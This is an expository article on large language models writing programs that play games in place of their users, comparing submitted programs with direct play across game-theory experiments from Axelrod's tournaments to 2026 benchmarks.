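# Large language models as programmers of strategies submitted to games

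## Submitting a program instead of playing

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs. Someone with a stake in a game can describe the game to the model and have it write a program to play in their place. The program then makes every move without any further call to the model. The person or organisation whose interests the program should serve is the principal, and the code that plays is the submitted program. In direct play, someone instead asks the model for each move as the game goes on.

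The arrangement is older than language models. Economists have asked people for complete plans of play since 1967, and political scientists have run tournaments between mailed-in programs since about 1980. Those researchers introduced much of the vocabulary and found several of the known pitfalls.

### The prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the choices of all the players. A payoff is a number that measures one player's result. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's decision. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

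Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, explained why two players may both defect even though both would score more by cooperating. Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it scores more whatever the other player does. When both players reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of 3. Taking turns at exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5.

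When the same two players meet again and again, each can let the next choice depend on what has happened so far. A strategy is a complete rule of this kind: it says what to do after every possible history of play. The most famous one, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats the opponent's last move. In the programming language Python it takes a few lines, and a strategy that always defects takes fewer:

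```python
def tit_for_tat(my_moves, their_moves):
    if len(their_moves) == 0:
        return "C"
    return their_moves[-1]

def always_defect(my_moves, their_moves):
    return "D"
```

Both functions take two inputs, each side's moves so far, and return a single letter. A tournament program can call any entry that follows this interface, however simple or elaborate the code inside. Five rounds between these two go as follows.

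| Round | Tit for tat | Always defect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 and 5 |
| 2 | D | D | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | D | D | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 and 1 |
| 5 | D | D | 1 and 1 |
| Total | | | 4 and 9 |

Tit for tat loses this match. But two copies of tit for tat would score 15 points each over five rounds, while two programs that always defect would score only 5 each, so the better entry for a tournament depends on the other entries.

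### Best response, equilibrium, exploitability and selection

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against given opponents. The best response to a program that always defects is to always defect too, which earns 5 points over five rounds, compared with 4 for tit for tat.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two programs that always defect are in a Nash equilibrium, because if either cooperated in a round, it would score 0 instead of 1 in that round. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before. Axelrod extends this reasoning back to the first move.

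Now suppose the match is open-ended, and after each round another follows with probability *w*. Two tit for tat programs then expect 3/(1 − *w*) points each. Because tit for tat looks back only one move, a player who wants to exploit it has only two alternatives worth checking. Constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Constant defection is no better than cooperating once *w* reaches 1/2, and alternation is no better once *w* reaches 2/3. A pair of tit for tat programs is therefore also a Nash equilibrium when *w* is at least 2/3.

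Exploitability is the most a strategy can lose to any opponent. A program that always cooperates falls 5 points further behind a constant defector every round, whereas tit for tat can never trail by more than the 5 points in the table above. Some studies measure exploitability only against a fixed set of opponents, which can miss an opponent outside the set that would exploit the strategy more.

Selection dynamics model a population in which strategies that earn more become more common. If three tit for tat programs and three constant defectors all play one another in five-round matches, each tit for tat program scores 42 points and each defector 37, so tit for tat tends to spread. A single tit for tat program among five defectors scores 20 points while each defector scores 29, so tit for tat tends to die out.

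### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well, so he asked experts to send him programs. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the results. The fourteen submitted programs and one that chose at random each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit for tat, the simplest of the fourteen, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, came first with an average of 504 points a match. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600.

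Axelrod circulated the results, called for new entries, and received 62, most from computer hobbyists. Entrants no longer knew how long a match would last. The rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so *w* was far above two thirds. In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported that tit for tat had won again. He credited its success to four traits: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does, and it is easy for an opponent to understand.

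Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, reanalysed the first tournament's score table. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not the tournament's winner.) Tit for tat did not outscore any opponent, and never can, because it defects only in response to a defection. A ranking by matches won would have put it last. They also split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent the group winners to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while the entry listed as T&C won 30%. Although the exercise applies new rules to old scores, and contestants who had known of a final might have submitted other programs, it shows that the winner depended on the scoring as well as on the code.

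The second tournament allows a stronger test, because the Fortran code of its entries survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got that code running again inside Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for this game. Each entry was a function with six fixed inputs: the opponent's last move, the turn number, the two running scores, a random number and the player's own last move. It returned 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. Because some entries depend on chance, Knight and colleagues ran the whole tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation, won about 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so with other random numbers Borufsen might well have won.

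*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* then added 209 strategies from the library, for a field of 272. Borufsen's program finished 16th, the highest of the original entries and ahead of tit for tat. It also finished ahead of tit for tat when only the original entries played and each move had a 1% chance of being flipped by error. In a post with the same title, Knight (2025) wrote of the 1980 result, "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

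That seems right, but the larger field isn't neutral either. Eleven of its top fifteen strategies were trained automatically, and Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, note that such strategies had trained against the library's own contents. In effect, they had practised on most of the opponents they later beat, while the entrants of 1980 had to guess what they would face. Glynatsi and Knight's own results depend less on any one field, because they drew thousands of random line-ups from 195 strategies. In their tournaments without errors and with a fixed length, tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table, which is respectable for two lines of logic but doesn't make it a general solution.

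The reconstruction also showed that a bug can make a submitted program play differently from how its author intended. Danny Champion's program, which came second in 1980, came 12th in the reruns. Knight and colleagues found that its code never set one counter to zero, so a count from one match could carry over into the next. They corrected the fault for their reruns, but nobody knows whether it affected the original result.

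### The strategy method

Economists came to the same practice while trying to solve a different problem. An observer sees only the moves people make, and many strategies fit any one record of play. In 1967, Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method, in which subjects play the game for a while, then write down a complete strategy, which they may later revise. In a lighter version, subjects only state their choice at each point the game might reach.

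*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviews 29 comparisons between decisions people made in advance and decisions they made in the moment. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine gave mixed results. The clearest difference was in punishment. In one experiment, subjects could pay to punish a partner who had sent a misleading message and then acted against them; 56% did so when they faced the act itself, but only 28% when they had to decide beforehand. These results about people can't be assumed to hold for language models without a test, but they show that the same kind of player can behave differently when asked for a strategy than when asked for a move.

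Uhlich, Mitzkewitz and Selten (1997) applied the method in full in *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players*, which Mitzkewitz (2018) reprinted in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*. In the summer of 1987, 24 economics students in Bonn each played one of two firms sharing a market. In each of 20 periods, both firms chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, the firms produce 111 and 69 units, but both would earn more if both produced less. The students played the game against each other, most of them three times. They then wrote programs in Pascal for three tournaments, with time to revise them in between.

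The programs did better after revision. In the first tournament they earned, on average, slightly less than the equilibrium would have given them (before fixed costs), and in the last one they earned 5% more in one firm's role and 11% more in the other's. Both sides did better than at the equilibrium in 983 of the last tournament's 1,012 games. The successful programs differed from what an economics textbook would suggest, and only 5 of the final 23 made any prediction of the opponent's behaviour. As Uhlich and colleagues describe it, the typical program aimed at a division of the market that its author thought fair, and answered each step towards or away from that point with a similar step. Tit for tat does much the same in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only sensible point to aim at. However, the programs all came from one seminar, whose members had played and discussed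 the game together, and the researchers caution that another group might have developed a different style.

The seminar also provided early examples of what goes wrong with submitted programs. Four of the 24 entries to the first tournament could not run, because they divided by zero or took the root of a negative number. One student handed in a reasonable written strategy, but the accompanying program was a fixed list of outputs, irregular enough to hide the mismatch. Two students conspired by writing programs that opened with outputs running to many decimal places, recognised each other by these digits, and then maximised their joint profit. The organisers stopped this by replacing the eighth decimal of every output with a random digit. Seventeen years later, a team from Southampton University did the same on a larger scale in an anniversary prisoner's dilemma tournament. Glynatsi and Knight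 recount that the team entered 60 programs, which could recognise each other and sacrifice their own scores for a chosen few, and took the top three places.

### A language model as the programmer

The sequence stays much the same when a language model takes the programmer's place. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

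The principal gives the model an instruction that explains the game and its payoffs. The instruction may also include a disposition, the attitude that the strategy should have; Willis and colleagues asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies. The model first describes in ordinary language how it would play. A further request is then used to turn this description into a Python function that, like the functions above, takes the history of the game and returns "cooperate" or "defect". A different model can write the code. Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o program the strategies of both models because they wanted to compare the strategies and not the programming skill.

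Running unknown code is risky, so Willis and colleagues then checked every function by hand before using it. When they found a bug, they fixed it if they could tell what the code was meant to do, and otherwise discarded the strategy and asked for another. Because of these repairs, the results leave out failures that a principal without a programmer would face. A program that runs may also not match its description, as the Bonn student showed. Willis and colleagues confirmed that their aggressive programs defected more on average than their cooperative ones, but they give no guarantee for any single program.

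After submission the program is fixed. In their tournaments each pair of programs played 1,000 rounds, and neither model took any further part.

Before submission, the principal can ask the model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy, as Willis and colleagues did in one variant. After a match, the model can also receive the results and write a new version for the next match, as the students in Bonn did between tournaments.

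### Three rules about who can read the code

Experiments with submitted programs also differ in what the other side learns about the code, and this changes the game itself.

Under the simplest rule, each program receives only its opponent's moves, not its code, as in Axelrod's tournaments, the Bonn seminar and the study by Willis and colleagues. A strategy can still be inferred from its moves, and tit for tat becomes recognizable within a few rounds.

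In other experiments, whoever writes the next version of a program can first read the code that rivals submitted in the previous round of competition. They can then tailor their program to a particular rival. Against tit for tat in a match of exactly 200 rounds, the best response is to cooperate 199 times and defect at the end, which scores 602 points instead of the 600 for cooperating throughout. Disclosure can also encourage cooperation. The entrants to Axelrod's second tournament had not received each other's code, but they had read his analysis of the first and knew how well tit for tat had done. Knight and colleagues think that many of them therefore wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated with it, which would explain why the programs cooperated in about 75% of their moves.

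The most radical rule gives each program its opponent's source code as input, alongside the history of moves or instead of it. Games with this rule are called open-source games, and a Nash equilibrium among the programs is called a program equilibrium. Axelrod's analysis excluded this situation by assuming that players could not commit to a strategy or be sure of each other's next move. A program that cannot change once the match begins is already a kind of commitment. If the opposing program can also read its code, it can base its choice on what that code would do, even before either side has moved.

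## Choosing each move or writing the strategy once

A principal with access to a language model can have it choose each move directly or have it write a program to submit. The choice matters partly because a model that answers one question at a time finds it hard to do some things that one line of code does reliably.

### Randomising

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the choices match, and loses a point if they don't. An opponent can beat a predictable player every time, so in the only Nash equilibrium both choose heads with probability one half. Game theorists call a strategy that assigns probabilities to moves a mixed strategy.

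*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) tested this game on Mistral v0.3, a small open model. The model could describe the equilibrium correctly, but in 1,000 separate trials it chose heads 77.9% of the time, and 81.6% when the prompt told it to follow the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, it never chose paper when given a plain prompt, and it chose scissors 74.6% of the time when told to follow the equilibrium. Yet when asked for its choice as Python code, the model wrote a call to a random number generator that picks each move with equal probability, which is the equilibrium in both games.

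That code was right only for the textbook versions. Silva then changed the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors so that paper won 2 dollars from rock instead of 1. In the new equilibrium, rock and paper each have probability 1/4 and scissors has 1/2. The model again wrote code that randomised correctly but chose all three moves equally often. Against this program, an opponent who always plays paper wins 2 dollars a third of the time and loses 1 dollar a third of the time, for an average profit of 33 cents a round.

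Mistral v0.3 is now an old model, but later models have shown the same weakness. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that weaker models were predictable whatever the prompt, while stronger ones randomised more if the prompt stated that uniform random play was the equilibrium. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models worked out the right strategy for a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes but didn't follow it.

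*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested separately how models choose probabilities and how well they follow them. Without a tool for drawing random numbers, the models almost always made the same choice, and when the prompt prescribed probabilities they usually took the likelier move. Reasoning didn't fix this, and models that could see their own past choices alternated between moves or filled quotas. With the tool, every model followed prescribed probabilities closely. But some models stopped using it as their own prize for one of the moves rose, even though a player's equilibrium probabilities in this game depend only on the opponent's prizes.

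A direct player with a random number tool can therefore mix about as well as a program, and it may not even need the tool. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method in which the model first writes a random-looking string and then derives its move from it. The paper reports that this protected a model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs in matches of 100 rounds. Unlike the programs, the model couldn't use the full history, so it had no chance to exploit them. Code offers randomness by default, but somebody still has to find the right probabilities.

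### Recognising a pattern and acting on it

Choosing each move at random with equal probability is safe, but it scores less than it could against a weak opponent. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors against opponents with simple habits, with 2 points for a win and 1 for a tie. GPT-4 needed about three rounds to catch on to an opponent who never changed moves, and it gradually improved against opponents who cycled through their moves. But against an opponent who chose a favourite move 70% of the time, all three models did about as well as random guessing, which averages 1 point a round, while always playing the move that beats the favourite averages 1.55.

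A short program can deal with that opponent:

```python
import random
BEATEN_BY = {"R": "P", "P": "S", "S": "R"}

def beat_the_favourite(my_moves, their_moves):
    if len(their_moves) == 0:
        return random.choice("RPS")
    favourite = max("RPS", key=their_moves.count)
    return BEATEN_BY[favourite]
```

The function counts the opponent's past moves and plays whatever beats the most common one. The count is not very informative until a few rounds have passed, and Fan and colleagues' matches lasted only ten rounds. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what a model could find in a long history of moves.

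Fan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 sometimes failed to act on its own correct predictions, an inconsistency that code avoids. In another game, one of the opponent's two options gave the opponent a higher payoff whatever the model did, so the opponent's choice was easy to predict. GPT-4 predicted it correctly in at least 95% of trials but chose its own best reply in only 60 to 75%. When the prompt stated the opponent's choice, GPT-4 chose the best reply every time. In the function above, the last line chooses the reply based on the prediction. An error in that line would make the reply wrong in every round, but it would be easy to notice.

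### A thousand rounds against 43 bots

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements over a much longer history. Each match of rock-paper-scissors lasted 1,000 rounds, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponents were 43 hand-written bots from international programming competitions, ranging from one that always plays rock to past winners that run many predictors and follow whichever is doing best.

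The study used three measures. The average return is a player's mean score per match across all 43 bots. The worst loss is the player's losing margin against the bot that beat it most heavily, which measures exploitability within a fixed set of opponents. The aggregate score is the average return minus the worst loss, so it penalises a player who beats most bots but loses heavily to one.

| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate score |
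|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters, playing directly | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, best variant | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |

The direct player won almost every round against the crudest bots, scoring 995 points against the one that always plays rock. It lost to 18 of the 43 bots, though never by much. The programs scored lower on average, but their worst loss was smaller. Overall the two approaches are tied, given the reported uncertainty of ±9.8 in the programs' aggregate score. The scores in both rows are also slightly inflated, because the programs come from the best of fourteen variants and the direct player is the best of four model sizes, all ranked on the same 43 bots.

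The comparison doesn't show which arrangement is better, because different models did the two jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models of 2025, wrote the programs by revising them against its own earlier ones, while Gemma 3, a much smaller open model, played directly. Nobody knows how Gemini would have scored as a direct player. Gemma also didn't play quite as a chatbot would. Hennes and colleagues used a version trained only to continue text, had it predict the opponent's next move from the record of the match, and then played the move that beats the prediction. In earlier work, Chinchilla, an older 70-billion-parameter model, had an aggregate score of 155.2 with the same method, higher than the programs scored.

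The two approaches differ more clearly in how many model calls they need. The direct player needs 1,000 calls per match, so Gemma's row in the table, with 16 matches against each of the 43 bots, took 688,000 calls. Under the settings that Hennes and colleagues give, a complete run of program writing took at most 220 calls, and the finished programs could then play any number of matches without another call.

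### A program that cannot change its approach

A submitted program can adapt to its opponent, but only in ways written into its code. The function that counters the opponent's most frequent move adjusts to whichever move that is, but it only counts moves, so it can't detect an opponent cycling through rock, paper and scissors. An opponent who works out the rule can do more damage by manipulating the count and beating the predictable reply. A model that chooses each move directly may detect the problem and try another approach.

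*RevengeBench* (2026) measured how vulnerable fixed code is to an opponent who keeps revising. A language model had five rounds to write and improve a program to beat a target program that never changed. In one condition the model had only the rules of the game. In another it also had a reconstruction of the target's code, inferred from the target's behaviour, and in a third it had the real code. Every model tested won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code. Keeping the source secret therefore gives only partial protection if rivals can watch the program play.

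The experiment didn't include models that choose each move directly as targets, so it doesn't show that they would have resisted better. Rewriting the program between matches restores some adaptation and takes only a few more model calls, but the program can't be rewritten during a match.

### The same model in both roles

Two studies from 2026 come closer to a fair comparison because in each, the same model both played and programmed. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 16 one-player text games such as Blackjack and the number puzzle 2048. The model earned an average reward of 0.673 out of a maximum of 1 when it played directly, while its programs earned 0.870. The programs also slightly outscored a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, which earned 0.844 by playing directly. However, GPT-5.2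 did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and the other eight were ties. The GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640, while the programs cost almost nothing to run.

Lou and colleagues let Gemini revise each program up to 256 times (89 on average) using feedback from the game. Some of the programs' gain may therefore come from practice that the direct players lacked. But this practice is part of the benefit of writing programs, because a program can retain lessons from earlier attempts.

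*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in video games that keep running while the model thinks. On 31 tasks, programs written by the open model Qwen3.8-27B got 32.3% of the way to the goal on average, and the same model playing directly got 26.5%. The 95% interval for the difference, −1.6 to 13.2 points, includes zero. The scoring also favoured the programs, because it used their best result from up to eight one-minute attempts, while the direct player had a single three-minute attempt.

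Speed, however, made an obvious difference. The games accepted an action every 0.2 seconds, but a typical request to the model took more than 4 seconds. Even when Qiu and colleagues had the model plan several seconds ahead, it had no action ready 43% of the time. A program the model wrote for the game 2048 typically responded in about 5 milliseconds.

Neither study tests strategy in the game-theoretic sense. Lou and colleagues limited their complete programs to one-player games because two-player games are much harder to program. A good player must reason about the opponent's replies, often by searching through possible continuations during the match.

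### Writing the game instead of the strategy

In a third arrangement, the model writes a simulator of the game, called a code world model, and a search algorithm chooses the moves. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simulator as a few functions: one lists the legal moves in a position, one returns the position that follows a move, and others give whose turn it is, what each player can observe and the payoffs at the end. In games with hidden cards, another function guesses a course of play that fits what the player has observed.

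Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five games played at random. The model wrote a simulator, and automatic tests checked whether it reproduced the records. If any tests failed, the model saw the failures and tried again, until every test passed or it had made 500 attempts. During a match, Monte Carlo tree search chose each move by playing out 1,000 continuations in the simulator, focusing on the moves that had done best so far. The finished player makes no calls to the model, so it counts as a submitted program, even though nobody wrote down its strategy.

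The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly, with the same rules and records. The simulator player matched or beat it in nine of ten games. These are its results in the five games without hidden information, over 200 matches each. Lehrach and colleagues invented the last two games so that neither could have been in the model's training data.

| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
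| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |

A player forfeited if it attempted an illegal move or failed to give a valid one in time, and the arena didn't list the legal moves. Every win in backgammon and nearly every win in the chess variant came from a forfeit, so those results are weak evidence about strategy. They might also be easy to reverse, because a direct player would rarely forfeit if it had a program to check whether its moves were legal. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote small programs of this kind in *AutoHarness*, and they reached 100% accuracy in tests on 145 games. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence for the simulator, because the direct player almost always made legal moves in those games and still lost.

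Lehrach and colleagues also matched their player against the same search algorithm running on the game's true rules. They describe the two as similarly good, but their detailed results don't support this for backgammon, where the player using the written simulator lost 92% of matches when it moved first and 93% when it moved second. In the card game gin rummy, the model never wrote a correct simulator. The resulting player beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited nearly every match, and against search on the true rules, the player itself forfeited 94% of matches.

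*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but also showed that a simulator can predict random games accurately and still lead to bad play. Random players seldom reach the positions that matter in games between good players, so a simulator can pass tests on random games even if it gets a rare but decisive rule wrong.

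## What the principal, the model and the opponent each know

The principal can examine a submitted program before the first move, and sometimes the opponent can too. Someone also has to run it. If the model plays directly, they have nothing to examine until it moves. The people involved therefore have to trust one another about different things in the two cases.

### What the principal can check

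Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, list inspection as an advantage of written strategies because a developer can read a program, test it and reject it before it plays. If the game is short, the developer can test the program on every possible history. In their games, a program receives only the number of other players who cooperated in each round. With three other players, that number ranges from 0 to 3, so a seven-round game has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories in which the program must choose. Willis and colleagues ran every program through all of them to compare the models' habits, and a principal could do the same. But their actual matches lasted 20 rounds, so a complete test would have to cover about 367 billion histories even with only four players.

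The principal's instruction determines very few of these choices. Willis and colleagues described the game and asked for an attitude with a word such as "selfish" or "prosocial", because they expect real users to be about as vague. The model fills in the rest, partly from its own habits. In their 2025 study of the prisoner's dilemma, Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often compared their own running score with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. A principal who wants a high total might object to that comparison, since tit for tat won two tournaments without outscoring any opponent in a match.

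The code may also fail to do what the model's description says. In the 2026 study the same model wrote both, and Willis and colleagues checked only that the code ran without errors on sample histories. They kept programs with faulty logic because a user would receive those too. A principal who reads only the description could therefore approve a strategy different from the one the code plays.

A principal who can't read code can still run test matches or ask another model to read the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the source code of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. The researchers got the correct answers by running the programs, which a principal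 could also do. A second model would be more useful for questions that a few test matches can't settle, but its accuracy on those is unknown.

None of these studies compared principals who inspected their programs with principals who didn't, so the benefit of inspection has been argued for but not shown. Willis and colleagues assume in their simulations that a strategy is usually opaque even to the person using it.

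### Commitment in the game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the principal's payoff.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Principal swerves | 3 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| Principal goes straight | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In the two Nash equilibria without randomising, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each goes straight with probability one half, so they collide a quarter of the time and each gets an average payoff of 2.

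Suppose the principal submits a program that always goes straight, and the opponent reads it before choosing. The opponent can now get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so an opponent who cares only about the payoff swerves, and the program earns 4. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this kind of commitment, in which a player sends an agent with irreversible instructions, to work by the economist Thomas Schelling from 1956 and 1960. As Huck and Müller (1998) summarise in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Schelling required that the commitment be irreversible and that the rival reliably learn of it.

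If the principal can replace the program until the last moment, the threat to go straight is weak. If the opponent insists on going straight, the principal would rather switch to a program that swerves and get 1 instead of 0. An opponent who knows this has little reason to swerve.

Hiding the program also removes its effect. If the opponent expects the principal to swerve, the opponent will go straight, and the hidden program earns 0 where swerving would have earned 1. If the opponent expects the principal to go straight, the opponent will swerve, but then the principal could have earned the same 4 without a program. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) makes this argument more generally for contracts between a principal and a hired agent. Hidden contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent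 to do the job and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz found that when these conditions fail, even a hidden contract can serve as a commitment.

A program needs no pay and makes no effort, so Katz's negative result seems to apply well to it. The result may not apply to the model that writes the program. If everyone knew that a certain model only wrote programs that go straight, a principal could commit by visibly choosing that model, even with the code hidden. This extends Katz's reasoning, and none of these studies tested it.

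In the worst case, both principals submit "always straight". They collide and earn 0, although each program would have earned 4 if the other side had read it in time. The possible payoff of 4 gives both principals a reason to commit early, but committing doesn't help if both do so before either can read the other's code.

### How secret a hidden program stays

An opponent who can't read a program may still work out what it does by watching its moves. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ROTE. A language model writes many short Python programs that might explain the moves so far, and ROTE then weights them by how well they predict those moves. For each correct prediction, it multiplies a program's weight by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that allows for errors. For each wrong prediction, it multiplies the weight by ε divided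 by the number of possible moves other than the one predicted. The most heavily weighted programs then jointly predict the next move.

Suppose an observer in the prisoner's dilemma plays C, D, C, the hidden program plays C, C, D, and ε is 0.1. If the three candidates below start with equal weights, tit for tat quickly gains the largest weight.

| Candidate | Predicted moves | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
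| Tit for tat | C, C, D | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 89% |
| Always cooperate | C, C, C | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 10% |
| Always defect | D, D, D | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 1% |

If the observer had cooperated in all three rounds, tit for tat and "always cooperate" would have predicted the same moves, and the observer could not have told them apart by calculation. Observation shows only what a program does in situations that actually arise, so somebody has to defect, and accept the consequences, for the observer to learn how the program responds to a defection.

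Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where ten hand-written programs patrolled, searched or carried coloured blocks. Using a 16-billion-parameter model by DeepSeek, ROTE predicted the programs' moves better than three alternatives: a neural network trained to imitate the behaviour, a method that infers beliefs and goals, and a language model asked directly for the next move. Its predictions were not significantly worse than those of human observers. Programs that ROTE inferred from 20 steps in one layout also predicted behaviour in a new layout, though less accurately. In a household simulator, where the agents were language models doing chores, ROTE again predicted better than the alternatives.

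These agents were not competing with the observer for payoffs and had no reason to disguise their behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a method can recover routines from behaviour, but not how quickly it would work on a rival's program in a game. *RevengeBench*, described in the previous section, comes closer to that setting, since its models won more often when they had a reconstruction of the target's code.

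The opponent can also try to guess the program before seeing any moves. If both sides use the same model, the opponent can repeatedly describe the game to it and see what it writes. This makes some habits easy to discover. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues observed that both models' cooperative and neutral strategies mostly began by cooperating and then roughly followed tit for tat. But the opponent would have to guess which disposition the principal asked for, and a model doesn't write the same program every time. Even within one disposition, some programs did much better than others. The opponent would therefore have a range of likely programs. How much that helps is unknown, because Willis and colleagues did not have anyone play using such guesses.

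Sharing a model also makes it more likely that both principals submit the same program. If both ask for an aggressive chicken program, both may receive "always straight" and earn 0. If they submit identical programs that go straight with probability *q*, each earns 3 − *q* − 2*q*² on average. This is highest when *q* is zero, so principals who are sure they will get identical programs should want one that always swerves. Either principal could then gain by submitting a different program.

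### When the opponent's information is slightly wrong

An opponent who relies on inference and guesswork understands the program imperfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argued that committing first loses its advantage if the other player observes the commitment even slightly imperfectly. Huck and Müller illustrate this with a game in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

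| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80 and 2.40 | 1.60 and 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40 and 3.20 | 3.20 and 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader should therefore play S and earn 4.80. If the follower does not see it, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader earns 3.20.

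Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat a C signal as an error and play S anyway. But the leader could then do better by switching to C, which earns 6.40, so the follower can't be certain of S in equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to play C, as they would if there were no signal.

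Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. In that equilibrium, with 1% noise in the game above, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after an S signal and about half the time after a C signal. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

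Huck and Müller tested the disagreement with students, using 20 leaders and 20 followers at each level of noise. They played five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Followers mostly went along, so the results favour van Damme and Hurkens. Oddly, with perfect signals only 14 leaders chose S in the last round, which Huck and Müller attribute to boredom. The students knew exactly how often the signal was wrong, whereas an opponent who has inferred a program from its moves usually won't.

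Noise causes a different problem in chicken. The outcome in which the principal goes straight and the opponent swerves is already an equilibrium without commitment, so noise can't remove it. But noise also allows the opposite outcome. The opponent can go straight whatever the signal, believing that the principal submitted a program that swerves and that any evidence to the contrary is an error. An opponent that can read the code perfectly can't dismiss the evidence this way.

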